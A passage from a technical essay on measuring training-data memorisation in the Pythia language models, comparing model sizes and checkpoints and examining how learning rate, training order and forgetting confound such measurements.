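*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* treats each smaller model as a predictor of what the 12B model memorised. Recall and precision work as they did for checkpoints, with the smaller model in place of the earlier checkpoint. For the 6.9B model, recall is 0.795 and precision is 0.884. For every 100 sequences that the 12B model memorised, the two models therefore share 79.5, 20.5 belong to the 12B model alone, and the 6.9B model has memorised about 10.4 others (79.5 / 0.884 − 79.5). The same calculation for every size gives this table:

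| Smaller model | Shared | Forward (12B only) | Reverse (smaller only) | Reverse as a share of forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 19.7 | 80.3 | 0.9 | 1% |
| 160M | 28.9 | 71.1 | 1.6 | 2% |
| 410M | 40.1 | 59.9 | 2.6 | 4% |
| 1.0B | 51.2 | 48.8 | 3.8 | 8% |
| 1.4B | 55.4 | 44.6 | 4.4 | 10% |
| 2.8B | 65.8 | 34.2 | 6.6 | 19% |
| 6.9B | 79.5 | 20.5 | 10.4 | 51% |

When the 12B model is compared with the 70M model, almost every discordant pair runs in the expected direction. But excluding the embedding layers, as the Pythia paper recommends, the 12B model has about 600 times as many parameters, and the two models have little in common besides their data. The 6.9B model is a much closer control, since the 12B model has only 1.8 times as many parameters, but this comparison gives one reverse pair for every two forward pairs.

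The ratio of forward to reverse pairs is stable at about two to one. When twice as many tokens had to match, the 6.9B comparison had 22.5 forward and 11.4 reverse pairs. In the deduplicated models it had 19.3 and 9.9. The longer match affected the smallest model more, reducing its shared sequences from 19.7 to 14.0.

Before Pythia was released, Carlini and colleagues counted the sequences that one GPT-Neo size had memorised and another had not. The 6B model had memorised 14,792 sequences, including 4,070 that the 2.7B model had not, while the 2.7B model had memorised 1,426 that the 6B model had not. The 6B model had also memorised 10,273 sequences that the 125M model had not, and the 125M model had memorised 293 that the 6B model had not. But the GPT-Neo models do not share a data order, and Biderman and colleagues list further differences in training data, code and tokeniser. A text could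 therefore be memorised by only one of two models because they trained on it at different points or on different numbers of copies.

Even so, the GPT-Neo results resemble Pythia's. GPT-Neo models that differ 2.2-fold in size have 35% as many reverse pairs as forward pairs, between Pythia's 51% at 1.8-fold and 19% at 4.5-fold (own calculation). Differences in data order may therefore add few discordant pairs. This evidence is weak because the GPT-Neo study deliberately included many heavily duplicated texts, for which order should matter least.

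### Reverse pairs as an estimate of noise

A larger model should memorise more, so when only the smaller model recites a text, the cause seems to be an accident of training or a near-tie between two tokens. If such accidents are equally common in both directions, they would account for about 10.4 of the 20.5 forward pairs (texts that only the larger model recites) in the comparison with the 6.9B model, but only 0.9 of the 80.3 in the comparison with the 70M model.

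To see when this estimate holds, imagine that EleutherAI had trained each size many times from different starting weights. Let $q$ be the share of smaller models that would memorise a given text, and $r$ the share of larger ones. If the runs vary independently, one model of each size gives

$$P(\text{forward}) = r(1-q), \qquad P(\text{reverse}) = q(1-r), \qquad P(\text{forward}) - P(\text{reverse}) = r - q$$

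Subtracting the number of reverse pairs from the number of forward pairs therefore gives the true difference in how much the two sizes memorise, but it does not show which forward pairs are reliable. A text with $q = 0$ and $r = 0.5$ yields a forward pair half of the time and never a reverse one, yet a second 12B model would have only a 50% chance of memorising it. If the larger size is at least as likely as the smaller to memorise each text, the reverse count is only a lower bound on the noise (own derivation).

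Some reverse pairs reflect a real effect of model size rather than noise. Carlini and colleagues found 35 sequences that only their smallest model had memorised, compared with 2,860 that only the largest had. In one of the 35, a formatting error had cut "United Kingdom" short by a letter. The smallest model reproduced the error, while the two largest corrected it and so failed the exact-match test. For this sequence, $q$ is greater than $r$. Reading a hundred reverse pairs would give an idea of how common such cases are.

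Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, followed the scores of the same sequences from Pythia-410M to 2.8B and from 2.8B to 12B. More than 90% of highly memorised sequences stayed that way in the larger model, but a few dropped to a low score. The paper suggests that models memorise some sequences at random. The drops could also come from the scoring, since one extra word early in the output can bring a near-perfect score close to zero, or from differences in training data (own inference). The study used the deduplicated models, but the released 2.8B model of that suite appears to have been trained on the standard Pile, so the two models in each comparison may have seen a sequence a different number of times.

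The threshold proposed for checkpoints also helps here. The researcher keeps a forward pair only if the smaller model, given the true text, ranks the right token first in at most 24 of the 32 positions. For reverse pairs, the same limit applies to the larger model. If the ratio of forward to reverse pairs rises from 2:1 to 10:1 after filtering, the filter has removed much of the noise (own suggestion).

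### What McNemar's test adds

McNemar's test is the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes. It uses only the number of forward pairs $b$ and reverse pairs $c$:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If both models memorised the same share of sequences, $b$ and $c$ would differ only by chance, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of samples. In the comparison of the 12B and 6.9B models over the whole corpus, $b$ is about 486,000 and $c$ about 247,000, so the statistic is about 78,000. A random sample of 14,000 sequences, with some 72 discordant pairs, would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five (own calculations).

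With so much data, the test only confirms that the 12B model memorised more. It is more useful for small groups of texts, such as court opinions with at most five copies, where the two counts may be close. The test assumes that the texts are independent, so a researcher should count a software licence once, even if many files contain it. A significant result does not show which forward pairs would recur in another training run, or whether the larger model memorised those texts or merely predicts them better. A study should report $b$ and $c$ as well as the test result.

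### What else changes with size

Biderman and colleagues kept the data, batch size and number of steps constant across model sizes, but not the learning rate or the shape of the network. The last two columns of the table below give accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, at step 93,000 and at the end of training.

| Model | Layers | Width | Attention heads | Peak learning rate | LAMBADA, step 93,000 | LAMBADA, final |
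|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 0.00100 | 0.214 | 0.185 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 0.00060 | 0.368 | 0.328 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 0.00030 | 0.500 | 0.516 |
| 1.0B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 0.00030 | 0.549 | 0.562 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 0.00020 | 0.592 | 0.616 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 0.00016 | 0.633 | 0.647 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 0.00012 | 0.657 | 0.673 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 0.00012 | 0.684 | 0.705 |

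The peak learning rate of the 70M model is more than eight times that of the 12B model, so each exposure to a sequence moves its weights in larger steps, but so does all later training. It is unclear whether this makes the small model memorise more or less, and no comparison within the suite can separate the effect of learning rate from that of size. The 6.9B and 12B models have the same peak learning rate, which is another reason to prefer that pair. In the preliminary release, the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training for these two models and to a tenth of its peak for the smaller ones. In the current release, it falls to a tenth of its peak for every size.

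The 1.0B model has eight fewer layers than the 410M model but is twice as wide. It memorised 55 sequences in total for every 100 that the 12B model memorised, compared with 43 for the 410M model, so extra layers cannot explain the gain. The 1.4B model has the same width as the 1.0B model but eight more layers. Between these two, the total rose from 55 to 60 in the standard suite but only from 57 to 58 in the deduplicated one (own calculations). This suggests that width matters more than depth, but there is only one model for each size and corpus. Biderman and colleagues considered training each size several times but decided against it, estimating that 25 runs of every size would cost about $10 million.

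The two smallest models also got worse late in training. Their LAMBADA accuracy fell by roughly four standard errors after step 93,000 (own calculation), while every larger model in the standard suite improved. The two smallest deduplicated models declined as well. So the 70M model may fail to recite a text that it could recite 50,000 steps earlier. A study that uses either of these sizes should also score the checkpoint at step 93,000 and discard texts that the small model recited at that step.

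General ability rises with size, but not on every measure. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) reports that when Pythia models were trained further, the larger ones memorised faster but were slower to generalise correctly along a taxonomy of categories. These results are averages over three random seeds. A correction for general learning based on one benchmark could therefore be wrong for other kinds of text.

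Larger models also memorise different material. In the 2026 comparison of six model families, Chen and colleagues found that memorisation grew almost in proportion to the logarithm of model size, and that larger models memorised text with lower average token frequency. In Pythia, free text rose from 5.5% of memorised sequences at 1B to 8.6% at 12B. If the totals grew as in the table of forward and reverse pairs, about 12% of the net gain in memorised sequences would be free text (own calculation). This figure is rough because the study drew the same number of sequences from each part of the Pile it used, and left out several parts, including Books3, for copyright reasons. Its categories are also rough, since it counted Enron emails and patents as structural text, and ArXiv papers and maths exercises as free text.

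The same study measured how much of the prompt a model needs to recite a sequence. Larger models generally needed less, but the amount levelled off between Pythia-6.9B and 12B. The 12B model therefore seems to have memorised more texts than the 6.9B model without memorising them more firmly. This supports using the two as a pair, but only to compare behaviour, because internal parts do not correspond across sizes. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a signal of memorisation peaked at 67%, 92%, 38% and 69% of network depth in the four smallest models.

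### Did the larger model memorise the text or predict it?

A larger model might complete a contract or a block of code correctly because it is better at predicting such text in general, not because it has memorised that sequence. Carlini and colleagues tested this by giving the same Pile prompts to GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the Pile, and GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different collection of web text. A GPT-2 model completed about 6% of the test sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and the GPT-2 share hardly grew with model size. They concluded that larger models complete more training sequences because they have memorised more of them.

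That result comes from the sample with many duplicated texts. In a random sample of the Pile, the 6B model recited 7% of 1,000-token sequences, the 125M model 4% and the largest GPT-2 model 2%, so predictable text made up a larger part of what the models recited than in the duplicated sample. GPT-2 is also an imperfect baseline (own inference). It may have trained on some of the same licences and stock phrases, which would make them look predictable. But it probably trained on less code, so it may fail on programs that a Pile model could complete without having trained on them.

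Tiwari and colleagues got a less reassuring result with their prior-aware measure, which compares a continuation's probability after its own prompt with its probability after random prompts. They tested six sizes of OPT, from 125M to 13B, and three of LLaMA, drawing 5,000 random prompts for each continuation and repeating this five times. One set of tests used four-token names, such as those of people and places, another used 50-token continuations, and a third used 1,000 sequences known to occur only once in the Pile.

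The threshold for the ratio is each model's own average over stock phrases such as "Thank you for your time and consideration". Larger models had more sequences that passed the test, but these were generally a smaller share of all extractable sequences. Up to 90% of the extractable names failed, as did about 40% of the extractable sequences that occur only once. In the paper's interpretation, larger models increasingly reproduce text by generalising from common or nearly duplicated material.

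These percentages may not apply to Pythia. A four-token name is much easier to guess than 32 tokens of text. For the 50-token continuations, only 4 to 29 sequences passed in the OPT models, depending on model size and threshold, so any trend there rests on few cases. OPT also trained on a modified and deduplicated version of the Pile. Carlini and colleagues found that even the 66B OPT model had memorised a smaller fraction of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. If a model has memorised little, predictable text will make up much of what it can recite (own inference).

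The measure is also hard to compare across sizes. The paper notes that smaller models spread their probability more evenly, which compresses the ratio. The paper's estimate of a continuation's general probability is unbiased, but the proven upper bound on its standard error is 0.007 for 5,000 prompts (own calculation). That bound is too loose to be useful when the probability is far below one in a million, as it will be for most long continuations.

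For a forward pair, the change in the ratio between the two models is more informative than whether either one passes a threshold (own suggestion):

$$\log\frac{P_L(s \mid p)}{P_L(s)} - \log\frac{P_S(s \mid p)}{P_S(s)}$$

Suppose the larger model assigns a continuation a log-probability 16 nats higher than the smaller model does after the original prompt, but only 4 nats higher after random prompts. The other 12 nats are specific to the original prompt. This does not prove memorisation, because they could come from a pattern that begins in the prompt, such as a numbered list.

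A more direct check uses text that neither model trained on. The standard models never reached the last tenth of the Pile, which contains more than 16 million sequences. A researcher can remove any of these sequences that have copies in the part used for training, then run both models on the rest. In the trained sample above, there were about 1,600 more forward pairs than reverse pairs per million. If the difference were 150 per million in the untrained text (an invented figure), better prediction would explain about 9% of the larger model's advantage.

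For texts with few copies, a study can combine sizes with checkpoints (own proposal). Let $\Delta_L(x)$ be the change in the larger model's log-likelihood for text $x$ between a checkpoint before its first exposure and one after its last, and let $\bar\Delta_L(\infty)$ be the average change for similar untrained texts. The extra memorisation in the larger model is then

$$\left[\Delta_L(x) - \bar\Delta_L(\infty)\right] - \left[\Delta_S(x) - \bar\Delta_S(\infty)\right]$$

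For example, using invented numbers, if the passage gains 36 nats in the 12B model and 24 in the 6.9B model, while untrained texts gain 4 and 3, subtracting the untrained gains leaves 32 and 21 nats, a difference of 11. As with checkpoints alone, the estimate is reliable only as an average over texts chosen by when the models trained on them. It will be too high for texts chosen because they are forward pairs.

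## Confounds left by a single, fixed training order

All Pythia sizes in a suite share one training order, so in every model a passage in batch 29,296 has the same neighbours in the batch, the same place in the learning-rate schedule and about 113,700 training steps after it. Comparing more sizes doesn't show what would happen under another order, which makes it hard to tell whether a model memorised the passage because of its wording or because of when the passage appeared in training. The standard and deduplicated suites use different orders, but they also differ in how often texts recur.

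Agreement between model sizes is weaker evidence than it looks for the same reason. Lesci and colleagues found that the pattern of memorisation across training in Pythia-410M largely predicts the pattern in the 12B model. Part of this agreement may come from the shared training order and the same sampled texts (own inference). For example, a window that happened to contain texts that are easy to memorise would show more memorisation at every size.

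### Learning rate at exposure

The learning rate sets how far each batch moves the weights. Suppose that $g_j$ is the gradient of sequence $j$'s log-likelihood, $\eta$ is the learning rate and a batch has 1,024 sequences. With plain gradient descent, the step that includes text $x$ changes the text's log-likelihood by about

$$\Delta Y(x) \approx \frac{\eta}{1024}\left(\lVert g_x \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \ne x} g_x \cdot g_j\right)$$

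The first term in the brackets is the text's effect on itself, and the sum is the effect of the other 1,023 sequences. The learning rate multiplies both. Pythia's optimiser, Adam, also rescales gradients and carries momentum from earlier steps, so the formula is only a guide (own derivation).

Pythia's learning rate falls along a cosine curve from its peak to a tenth of the peak. The table does not account for the short warm-up at the start (own calculations).

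| Exposure step | Learning rate, share of peak | Steps left in training |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 133,000 |
| 50,000 | 75% | 93,000 |
| 95,000 | 33% | 48,000 |
| 130,000 | 12% | 13,000 |

Suppose a study finds that texts memorised near step 20,000 rely on different layers from texts memorised near step 120,000. The texts themselves could explain the difference, but so could the learning rate, which was at 96% of its peak near step 20,000 and 16% near step 120,000. A sign of this confound is that the jump in log-likelihood after exposure shrinks for every kind of text as the learning rate falls.

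The model itself also changes as the learning rate falls. *Position* cites work in which models absorbed new text most readily 10% to 20% of the way through training, even though they had more unused capacity earlier. Pythia's learning rate is already slightly below its peak at that stage. The learning rate alone would therefore not explain such a pattern (own inference).

### The rest of the batch

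The sum in the formula is large when other sequences in the batch resemble the text. The model's predictions on a court opinion will improve more if the batch contains ten other court opinions than if it contains source code, even if the model learns the same amount from the opinion itself. When checkpoints are a thousand steps apart, the effect of one batch is mixed with the effects of 999 others, so in practice the confound includes everything else the model trained on between the two checkpoints.

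An experiment on another model family shows how large the influence of related text can be. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training, replacing some of the original data with new documents. The log-likelihood of arXiv papers inserted once rose by 0.0232 nats per token more than that of similar held-out papers. But the held-out papers themselves gained 0.0421 nats per token over the original model. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv, so the model had trained on many related papers.

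If a text's neighbours in the training order are confounding the measurement, untrained texts of the same kind should also improve at the same checkpoint. Subtracting their change removes much of the effect, but subtracting the change in a general sample does not. Averaging over model sizes does not help either, because the text has the same neighbours at every size.

### Time left for forgetting

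After seeing a text at step 10,000, the model trains for another 133,000 steps and may forget it, whereas only 3,000 steps follow a text seen at step 140,000. If a researcher measures memorisation of both texts in the final model, the later one has an advantage unrelated to its content.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) found that models forget factual knowledge as a power law in training steps, quickly at first and then more slowly. In the OLMo experiment, the effect of one insertion was 68% of its measured peak after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. That decline is slower than an exponential but does not quite fit a single power law (own calculation). The longest intervals include only texts inserted early, when the learning rate was high, which may explain some of the difference.

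This confound affects size pairs even though both models have the same time to forget. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) reports that larger models tend to forget less during training, so the gap between two sizes should widen with time. As an invented example, suppose a text gains 20 nats in both models. Soon afterwards the larger model retains 90% of the gain and the smaller one 85%, a difference of 1 nat. Much later they retain 50% and 30%, a difference of 4 nats. Rare texts seen early in training would then be more likely than later ones to become forward pairs, which only the larger model recites. A researcher can check for this by comparing the exposure steps of forward pairs with those of texts that both models recite. If the forward pairs are clearly earlier, forgetting has helped to select them (own suggestion).

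*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* offers a possible reason. It attributes a constant forgetting effect in the lower parts of the network to continued training and weight decay, a routine shrinking of the weights. The effect was weaker in larger models.

### Copies before and after

An earlier copy of a text lets the model partly memorise it before the exposure under study, and a later copy restores memorisation that was fading. Either can matter as much as the exposure itself. When Banaei and colleagues inserted arXiv papers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 times, the average effect rose almost in proportion, from 0.0232 to 0.7258 nats per token, so missing one copy of a text thought to appear only once would roughly double the effect.

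The more copies a text has, the later its last copy is likely to appear. A single copy placed at random in the 143,000 steps is on average 71,500 steps from the end. With five copies, the last is on average about 24,000 steps from the end, where the learning rate is about 16% of its peak (own calculations). Texts with one copy and texts with five therefore also tend to differ in how recently the model last saw them and in the learning rate at that point.

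If an earlier copy of a sequence is missed, the model shows an unexplained improvement on that sequence, or even recites it, before the recorded exposure. In *The Impact of Training Order on Memorization and Forgetting*, Leybzon (2024) tested 112 OLMo-7B checkpoints, spaced 5,000 steps apart, on about 1.2 million of the model's training sequences. All the trained checkpoints, including the one at step 5,000, recited the same 1,127 sequences. At step 5,000, the model had covered about 1% of its first pass, which included some 13,000 of the sequences tested. If there were no other copies and the text could not be guessed, the model would have had to memorise one in twelve of those 13,000 and retain them to the end (own calculation). That is very unlikely, and Leybzon notes that many of the persistent sequences follow a template.

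A later copy of the text is easier to overlook. After the exposure, the text's log-likelihood either falls and then jumps again, or falls more slowly than that of similar texts. When checkpoints are few and widely spaced, either pattern can look like unusually durable memorisation.

### The second pass in the deduplicated models

After about step 95,000, the deduplicated models start a second pass through the same documents. They repeat about half of them before training stops, at learning rates below a third of the peak. Two texts from the same first-pass window can therefore end training with different numbers of exposures and very different times since the last one. A second jump after step 95,000 in a text with only one copy in the corpus indicates this repeated exposure. The second pass can cut documents in different places, so the researcher has to search for the words rather than the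 stored sequence.

The second pass doesn't erase the order of the first. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* describes the two passes as independent shuffles, yet still detected the first-pass order in most of the fine-tuned Pythia models it tested. It also detected that order in an OLMo 7B model that had trained on another 544 billion tokens.

Because of the reshuffle, chance decides which documents from a given first-pass window recur before training ends. Comparing the documents that recur with those that do not estimates the effect of a second exposure while holding the time of the first nearly constant (own suggestion).

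### The Poisson result

The first test for order effects in Pythia found none. Biderman and colleagues had expected the models to memorise late data more, because a model would have had less time to absorb it into its general representation. They took the 12B model of each suite and counted memorised sequences in successive groups of 512 training sequences. If memorised sequences occur independently and at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per group, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean:

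$$P(N = n) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^n}{n!}, \qquad \text{Var}(N) = \lambda$$

They compared the observed counts with the best-fitting Poisson distribution on a quantile-quantile plot, which sets the ranked values of one against those of the other. The fit was extremely close, so they concluded that training order has little effect on memorisation. They also warned developers that putting sensitive text at the beginning or end of training would not keep a model from memorising it. The only reason they gave for putting it at the beginning was that developers might then notice the problem before training ended.

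However, the plot contains no information about order. Shuffling the groups would leave it unchanged. A gradual rise or fall in the rate of memorisation could show up only as extra variation in the counts, and that extra variation is small. If the rate moves evenly from $\lambda(1-\delta)$ to $\lambda(1+\delta)$ over training, its variance is $\lambda^2\delta^2/3$, and

$$\text{Var}(N) = \lambda + \frac{\lambda^2\delta^2}{3}, \qquad \frac{\text{Var}(N)}{\lambda} = 1 + \frac{\lambda\delta^2}{3}$$

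With a mean of five per group and a drift of 10% either way, the variance rises by 1.7%. The Pythia paper does not state the mean, but the 1.62% memorisation rate for Pythia-12B implies about 8.3 per group. The fourth column of the table shows roughly how far the drift would move a count three standard deviations above that mean. All calculations are my own.

| Drift either way | Extra variance, mean 5 | Extra variance, mean 8.3 | Shift of a high count | Second half compared with first |
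|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 0.1 | 11% more |
| 20% | 6.7% | 11% | 0.5 | 22% more |
| 30% | 15% | 25% | 1.0 | 35% more |
| 50% | 42% | 69% | 2.6 | 67% more |

Counts are whole numbers, so a shift of half a unit would be hard to see on the plot. The model could memorise about a fifth more sequences from the second half of training than from the first, and the fit would still look good.

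The same counts could support a much stronger test. A formal test of the variance could detect even the 10% drift, because there are about 286,000 groups. Comparing the two halves of training would be even better. With that drift, the second half would contain about 119,000 more memorised sequences than the first, while chance would typically produce a difference of about 1,500 (own calculation).

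About 84% of the sequences that Pythia-12B memorised occur more than five times, so even a precise trend in the total would reveal little about rare texts. For a text with hundreds of copies, the position of any one copy hardly matters. If only the other 16% respond to position, and their rate drifts by 50% either way, the total drifts by 8% and the variance of the counts rises by 1.8%. The Poisson fit is good evidence against a large concentration of memorised sequences at either end of training, but it rules out very little for rare texts, which a within-sequence study mostly needs. A better test would count memorised sequences with at most five copies by their exposure steps (own suggestion).

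### Evidence that position matters

Studies that measure log-likelihood do find effects of position in the training order. Lesci and colleagues estimated the average effect of exposure for each thousand-step window in Pythia's first pass. Just after exposure, the effect was stronger early in training than late, and it followed the cosine learning-rate schedule. By step 95,000 the pattern had reversed. The effect was largest for the most recent windows, and for many windows it was no longer statistically significant.

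They suggest that the learning rate explains both patterns, because a higher rate imprints each text more strongly but also lets later batches overwrite more of it. They did not vary the learning rate independently of position, so this remains a hypothesis. They also advise developers to use earlier batches for text that should not be memorised, but they base this on their finding that the effect of an exposure levels off after about 25,000 steps.

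The OLMo 2 experiment supports both parts of the hypothesis. Its learning rate falls linearly to zero over 23,852 updates, and Banaei and colleagues scored the inserted documents at checkpoints a thousand updates apart. For documents inserted before update 4,000, the effect peaked at 0.0843 nats per token, and 21% of it remained at the end of training. For those inserted after update 20,000, it peaked at 0.0217, and 82% remained. Multiplying the peak by the fraction remaining gives about 0.018 nats per token in both cases (own calculation).

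Looking only at the final model would therefore suggest that timing makes almost no difference and that the model forgets nothing. In a regression on the final model, later insertions within the first 90% of the run had only a slight advantage. Banaei and colleagues attribute the near-cancellation to this particular schedule and warn against expecting it elsewhere. They also note that an insertion's timing determines both its learning rate and its place in the data mixture.

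*Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training*, a 2026 workshop study of OLMo-2 13B, also found an effect of timing. Data from the final cooldown phase became significantly more extractable than earlier data, despite fewer exposures. The study's summary doesn't give the size of this recency bias. The data mixture changes too in the last phase of OLMo 2 training, so some of the difference may come from the kind of text rather than recency (own inference).

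In *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, Leybzon and Kervadec report that memorisation rates in their tracking study were higher early in training and at the very end, and lowest midway. They also found that the model retained most of what it memorised early, and sometimes memorised forgotten examples again. In the thesis version, Leybzon tentatively advises developers to keep their most sensitive data away from both ends of training, which conflicts with Lesci and colleagues' advice to use earlier batches.

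### How far the results can be reconciled

*Position*, whose first author also led the Pythia paper, treats the original null result as superseded. It says later work, including that of Lesci and colleagues, confirmed that models memorise late training data more. That is fair for log-likelihood, the main measure in the two studies it cites, but neither study repeated the 32-token recitation test that produced the null result.

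The effects on log-likelihood are small compared with what recitation needs. An effect of 0.02 to 0.1 nats per token adds only 0.6 to 3.2 nats over a 32-token continuation, which would change the exact-match result only for texts already close to the threshold. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* reports correlations between likelihood and training order of at most about 0.1, which correspond to at most about 1% of the variation between texts (own calculations). Position in the training order can therefore have a real average effect on ordinary texts while hardly changing the number of recited sequences.

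The time of measurement also matters. The Poisson test used the final model, where stronger early imprinting and greater forgetting may partly cancel out. Lesci and colleagues followed texts from the moment of exposure, so they could separate the two effects. However, their main analysis ended at step 95,000, when the learning rate was still a third of its peak, so the balance between the effects could be different at the end of a standard run.

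The OLMo recitation results are harder to explain. Leybzon and Kervadec found large differences over training with the same 32-token test that gave a flat result in Pythia. The thesis used a much larger corpus, took its sequences from the beginnings of documents and removed repeated sequences from the sample. Any of these could matter, but none has been shown to explain the difference. We also can't assume that log-likelihood results carry over to recitation. In the OLMo-2 13B study, averaging the weights of several models produced loss values that suggested less overfitting, but text was often easier to extract from the averaged model than from any of its components.

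These results mean that the jump between two checkpoints after exposure depends on when in training the exposure happened. Subtracting the change in untrained texts can give a valid estimate for one window, but it doesn't make estimates from different windows comparable. Pairs of neighbouring checkpoints will tend to show larger effects early in training, and pairs that use the final model as the later checkpoint will tend to show larger effects for late exposures.

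Both models in a size pair train on a given text at the same steps, so the shared order helps when comparing them on that text. It is a weakness for studying which texts larger models memorise, because differences in forgetting can influence which texts become discordant, and another training order might produce a different set.

### Working with one order

The simplest protection is to compare memorised and non-memorised texts within each exposure window and then average the differences. After the warm-up, Pythia's learning rate changes by at most about 3% between neighbouring checkpoints (own calculation), so texts from the same window had almost the same learning rate, model state and time left to forget. Near the end of training, about 10,000 sequences become memorised in Pythia-12B per thousand steps. If 6% of them are rare, that leaves about 600, and fewer once the researcher requires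 an exposure in the same window (own calculation).

Much of the effect of an exposure can fade before the next checkpoint, so the comparison should also match texts on how many steps before that checkpoint they were seen. Splitting each window into four is enough to match them to within 250 steps.

If single windows yield too few texts, the next option is to group exposures by learning rate. The cosine schedule has two nearly flat stretches suited to this (own suggestion). After the warm-up, the learning rate stays within 10% of its peak until about step 30,000. The model develops a great deal in that period, so differences between exposure dates are more likely to reflect the model's state than the learning rate. From step 130,000 to the end, the learning rate falls only from 12% to 10% of the peak, while the number of training steps left after exposure falls from 13,000 to almost none.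 Comparing texts from that stretch in the final checkpoint of the standard models therefore mainly shows forgetting.

Texts from different windows should also be measured the same number of steps after exposure, for instance 10,000, and not only at the end of training. This equalises the time for forgetting but not the learning rate during that time. No grouping can fully separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the model's state, or the effect of a text from that of its neighbours in the batch. Separating them requires further training runs that place the same text elsewhere in the order.

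Each pair should come with its exposure steps so that others can regroup the data. The invented text from the labelling example has copies at steps 4,100, 18,250, 29,296 and 52,700, when the learning rate was 100%, 96%, 91% and 73% of its peak. Its control checkpoint, at step 52,000, follows three exposures, and its memorised checkpoint, at step 56,000, comes 3,300 steps after the fourth. For a size pair, the record should include the number of steps between the last exposure and the checkpoint used to compare the two models.

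## Further training runs that separate the text from its place in the order

A further training run can place the same passage at a different step. To see what this adds, we can write the memorisation of text $x$, exposed at step $t$, as a sum (own simplification):

$$M(x,t) = a(x) + f(t) + \text{noise}$$

The term $a(x)$ depends on the text, and $f(t)$ depends on the text's place in the order, through the learning rate, the state of the model and the amount of training that follows. One order pairs each text with only one step, so separating the two terms for a text takes a second run with that text at another step.

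Suppose a researcher picks two sets of memorised passages from one training order, set A from early in the run and set B from late. A second order happens to put set B early and set A late. The averages below are invented and are in nats per token.

| | Exposed early | Exposed late |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.09 (first order) | 0.05 (second order) |
| Set B | 0.06 (second order) | 0.02 (first order) |

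The sets differ by 0.07 in the first order. Comparing the two orders shows that 0.04 of this difference came from the sets' place in the order and 0.03 from the passages themselves.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (cited above as *Position*), point out that retraining on reshuffled data answers a different question from holding one actual run fixed. Resuming training from a checkpoint is a way to study a particular model, whereas retraining in a new order shows what the training recipe tends to produce.

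### Resuming training from a released checkpoint

The cheapest way to give a text a new place is to insert it into a short continuation of the original run. Huang and colleagues developed this method for Pythia, in five steps:

1. They collected 100 passages of 256 tokens, published after the Pile's cut-off at the end of 2020. The sources were Wikipedia, BBC News, GitHub, scientific papers and quotations from novels. They also made a shuffled version of each passage, with the same tokens in random order.
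2. They rebuilt the state of the optimiser. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, which the released checkpoints lack. The remedy is to go back to an earlier checkpoint, train forward with a fresh optimiser, and keep the averages it builds up.
3. They continued training the control model on ordinary Pile data, taken from steps 80,000 to 82,000 of the original order.
4. They trained the treatment model on the same data, except that a new passage replaced one example at regular intervals, either every 50,000 examples or every 10,000. Each run carried between 4 and 10 passages, less than 0.04% of the data.
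5. They measured the longest correct stretch for each passage, as in their single-exposure test.

Unlike an earlier checkpoint, the control model has had as much training as the treatment model. The two models are also similar enough that researchers can swap internal states between them.

### Later checkpoints memorise more

Huang and colleagues used the method to test whether better models memorise more readily. They resumed the 160M and 2.8B models from steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000. Within each size, every run used the same optimiser state and a constant learning rate, set to the value the original schedule reaches at step 80,000, so the runs differed mainly in their starting weights.

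Later checkpoints memorised longer stretches of the same passages, at both model sizes and both insertion rates. The 2.8B model also memorised more than the 160M model, although it had been trained on each passage 20 times, compared with 40 times for the smaller model.

Some of this difference could come from guessing, because a better model predicts new text better. In a related test on 160M models resumed from step 80,000, the control model correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the memorised sequences. But guessing can't explain all of the difference, because the later checkpoints also memorised longer stretches of the shuffled passages, which have almost no structure to guess from. Recording the control model's longest stretch at each checkpoint would show how much of the difference guessing accounts for (own suggestion).

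The experiment isolates one part of $f(t)$ for a text in the original run. At an equal learning rate, Pythia would memorise the text more readily at step 80,000 than at step 10,000. But the original learning rate was 99% of its peak at step 10,000 and only 47% at step 80,000 (own calculation), and Huang and colleagues found that a higher rate increased memorisation from every checkpoint. So when the original run reached an early text, the model was weaker but made larger updates.

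Lesci and colleagues found that the immediate effect of an exposure rises and falls with the learning rate, which suggests that larger updates usually matter more. But they measured log-likelihood after ordinary exposures, and recitation after many copies may behave differently (own inference). The model also has less time to forget late text before training ends.

Four resumed runs could separate the effect of the starting checkpoint from that of the learning rate (own suggestion). The researcher would resume training from the checkpoints at steps 10,000 and 80,000, run each once at the early learning rate and once at the late one, and insert the same texts in all four runs.

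### How far a resumed run resembles the original

As in the single-exposure test, small batches made each exposure stronger than in Pythia's training. The 160M runs used batches of 128 examples with 256 tokens each. A Pythia batch has 64 times as many tokens, so an inserted passage had 64 times as much weight in these runs (own calculation). Huang and colleagues expect such settings to have little effect as long as the control and treatment models share them. This is reasonable for comparing the two models, but memorisation in a real run may take a quite different number of copies.

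The 2.8B results have another weakness. As noted above, this model probably trained on the standard Pile, so it would have covered about half of that corpus by step 80,000. The latest checkpoint would therefore have already trained on much of the supposedly new background data, while the earliest would not have (own inference). The inserted passages were still new to every checkpoint.

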